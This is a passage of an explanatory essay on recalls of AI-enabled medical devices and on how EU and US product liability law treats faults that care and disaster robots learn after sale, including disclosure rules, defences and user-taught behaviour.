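Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Both this study and the one by Ren and colleagues found more recalls among devices whose makers had reported no clinical testing. In the Ren study, makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

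*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a similar recall rate of 5.8% and describes it as lower than the rate for devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, but their faults may be harder to notice. A nurse can easily tell that a pump is broken, but a tumour that software missed in a scan looks much like one that any doctor might have missed.

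These studies provide little evidence about learned faults, because nearly all the devices were frozen. They also count by device, so they can't show whether a fault was there at clearance or arrived with an update. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so their figures omit any fault corrected in a routine update. A recall also rests on the assumption that the copies share the fault. If one of fifty robots has learned to grip too hard, its maker can take back that robot, but the other 49 may be fine. They may also be about to learn the same thing, in which case the maker should change the learning rule in all fifty.

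### Incident reporting in aviation and for other robots

Aviation collects much better evidence. Airliners carry flight recorders, airlines must report serious incidents, and independent investigators examine accidents. American pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme. These reports include near misses, which are far more common than crashes and so reveal a trend sooner. Decades after Major Adams's last flight in the X-15, researchers were able to reconstruct it second by second from its records.

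Care and disaster robots do not seem to have an equivalent. The FDA's system covers a care robot only if it is a medical device, which excludes one sold as a household helper. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report security vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026 (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, *EU Trends and Developments*, 2026). This would cover a hacked robot, but not one that had learned to grip too hard. The Machinery Regulation will require safety logs, but owners would not learn from them about faults in other people's robots.

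Much of the public knowledge about disaster robots' failures comes from researchers who publish their own, as the Texas team did after its network misjudged the damage at Dekle Beach. These reports are useful, but they depend on academics being present, and a fire service whose robot blocked a tunnel may tell only its supplier.

### European liability for what a product learns

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".) Software counts as a product, and a maker may have to pay even if it was not careless. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

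A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union, courts must consider, among other circumstances, a product's "ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Under the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

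Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defence would have been very useful to makers of learning robots, but the Directive removes it for defects in software still within the maker's control. A maker has control for as long as it can supply updates, so the maker of a care robot with an internet connection would nearly always have it.

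A maker might therefore be tempted to sell a robot that learns but cannot receive updates, and then argue that any fault arose after the sale. That would be bad for safety, because nobody could correct a fault. The defence would probably fail too, because the injured person could reply that the defect was a learning rule without adequate limits, which was already in the robot when it was sold.

Another defence, which may prove more important, protects a maker if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A maker could argue that nobody could have predicted what one robot would learn from one family. But the relevant time includes the whole period in which the product was within the maker's control, so a maker that could have found the fault by reading the robot's data during that period will struggle to call it undiscoverable. Member states may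 also remove this defence for certain types of product. It is unclear how courts will apply it to learned behaviour.

The rules on evidence matter just as much, since an injured woman can't inspect a neural network. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The same presumption applies if the robot lacks logging equipment required by law. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, without having to explain how the AI works. The maker can contest each of these presumptions, but it needs good records of what the robot had learned.

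Local learning could weaken one of the claimant's advantages. Under the preamble, a court may treat a product as defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This works well for a batch of faulty pacemakers, but two care robots from the same batch may have learned different things, so a dangerous grip in one is poor evidence of a defect in the other. The claimant would do better to show that both robots had the same inadequate limits on learning.

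According to the preamble, continuous learning may cause a "substantial modification" to a product, in which case the law treats the product as entering the market when the change happens. Product safety rules define what counts as substantial. Where they don't define it, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. A robot that adjusts its pace within the tested range would not meet this definition, but one that starts to predict illness from how its user walks might. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification may also bring an older product under the new rules, so a robot sold in 2025 could come under them because of something it learns in 2027.

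The Irish law firm Matheson, in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advises medical companies that regulatory approval is relevant but does not by itself rule out a defect. A maker that followed its approved change plan exactly could still have to pay. Recalls and updates don't automatically prove a defect, which is sensible, because otherwise a maker might hesitate to roll back a bad version.

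The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A privacy breach or discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. If a robot learns to stop giving a woman her reminders and she ends up in hospital, she may have a case, but she would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection, if it learns to film her undressed.

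### Updaters, hospitals, rescue services and families

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the maker's liability. They are not liable if they prove that the damage came from a part they did not affect. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could be such a modification.

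That should worry hospitals that tune a model to their own patients. But if the maker authorised the tuning, the change is still within its control and the maker remains liable. A hospital that uses the maker's own tuning tool as the manual describes is therefore in a fairly strong position. A hospital that copies the model and retrains it without telling the maker is in a weaker position, although it's unclear whether using the retrained model only on its own wards would count as putting a new product into service.

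A hospital can also be at fault without modifying anything, for example if its nurses reported a dangerous pattern and nobody acted. So can a rescue service that sends an untrained operator into a collapsed building. These claims come under national law and usually require proof of carelessness. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in such rules, but Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A fire service could not use the product liability rules to recover the cost of its own wrecked robot, since only individuals can claim and professional property is excluded.

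Families are in a different position because they neither sell the robot nor profit from it. Suppose a daughter keeps praising a robot for hurrying her mother along, and it eventually pulls the mother over. If the robot was defective, the daughter's part in the accident does not reduce what the maker owes the mother. But if the mother carelessly refused a safety update, a court could reduce her compensation. Courts must also consider the needs of a product's intended users and any misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. A maker can easily foresee that some users of a care robot will be forgetful, confused or inconsistent.

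National rules will differ in places. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order third parties, including suppliers, software providers and product safety authorities, to disclose evidence. This could help when the maker has the software but another company stores the robot's logs. Ireland had not published a draft law by early December. The United Kingdom is further behind, with a Law Commission consultation on treating software and AI as products running until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026).

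### The comparison with American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts generally ask whether a product was defective when the maker sold it, and they have not agreed on whether software by itself is a product. Someone injured by a learning robot would probably argue that its design was already defective when sold because it allowed the robot to learn something dangerous. Many courts would expect her to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a tighter cap on force. The European rules let her rely more directly on what happened after the sale.

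American claimants already have wide access to a maker's documents before trial, and the new European disclosure rules give Europeans some of the same access. But Americans have no general equivalent of the presumption that helps Europeans when a case is too technical to prove. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval blocks many state claims about devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lee and colleagues note that nearly all AI devices reached the market by an easier route, so the ruling protects few makers of medical AI.

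### When the user has taught the machine

Makers can object that users control what a device learns. If a patient family and an impatient one buy identical robots, and only the impatient family's robot learns to rush, it seems unfair to hold the maker liable for the difference. If makers have to insure against every household's habits, they may raise prices or stop selling robots that learn, and some people would lose a machine that suited them. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that at a German parliamentary hearing in April, the chamber of commerce warned that the new rules could make products more expensive. Its complaint was about the breadth of the law and the protection of trade secrets, not about learning in particular.

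But the maker decides what users can teach the robot. In the medication-reminder example, the woman complained, but an engineer had chosen to have the robot learn from complaints and had allowed it to drop a prescribed reminder. The maker also decides how fast the robot may change, which limits it can never cross and when it must ask someone. The maker sees data from many homes, while each family sees one robot, and can spread the cost of injuries across everyone who buys the product.

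This seems right for ordinary use, including careless use, but less convincing as a user's choices become more deliberate and better informed. If a physiotherapist sets a force limit of 80 newtons for one woman and her son uses a stolen password to raise it to 150, the maker has a fair case that he caused the injury. The maker does not have that case if the son chose the higher limit from the robot's own menu, which showed a warning few people would read. To tell these cases apart, a court would need to know who changed the limit, when, and what the robot had learned by then.
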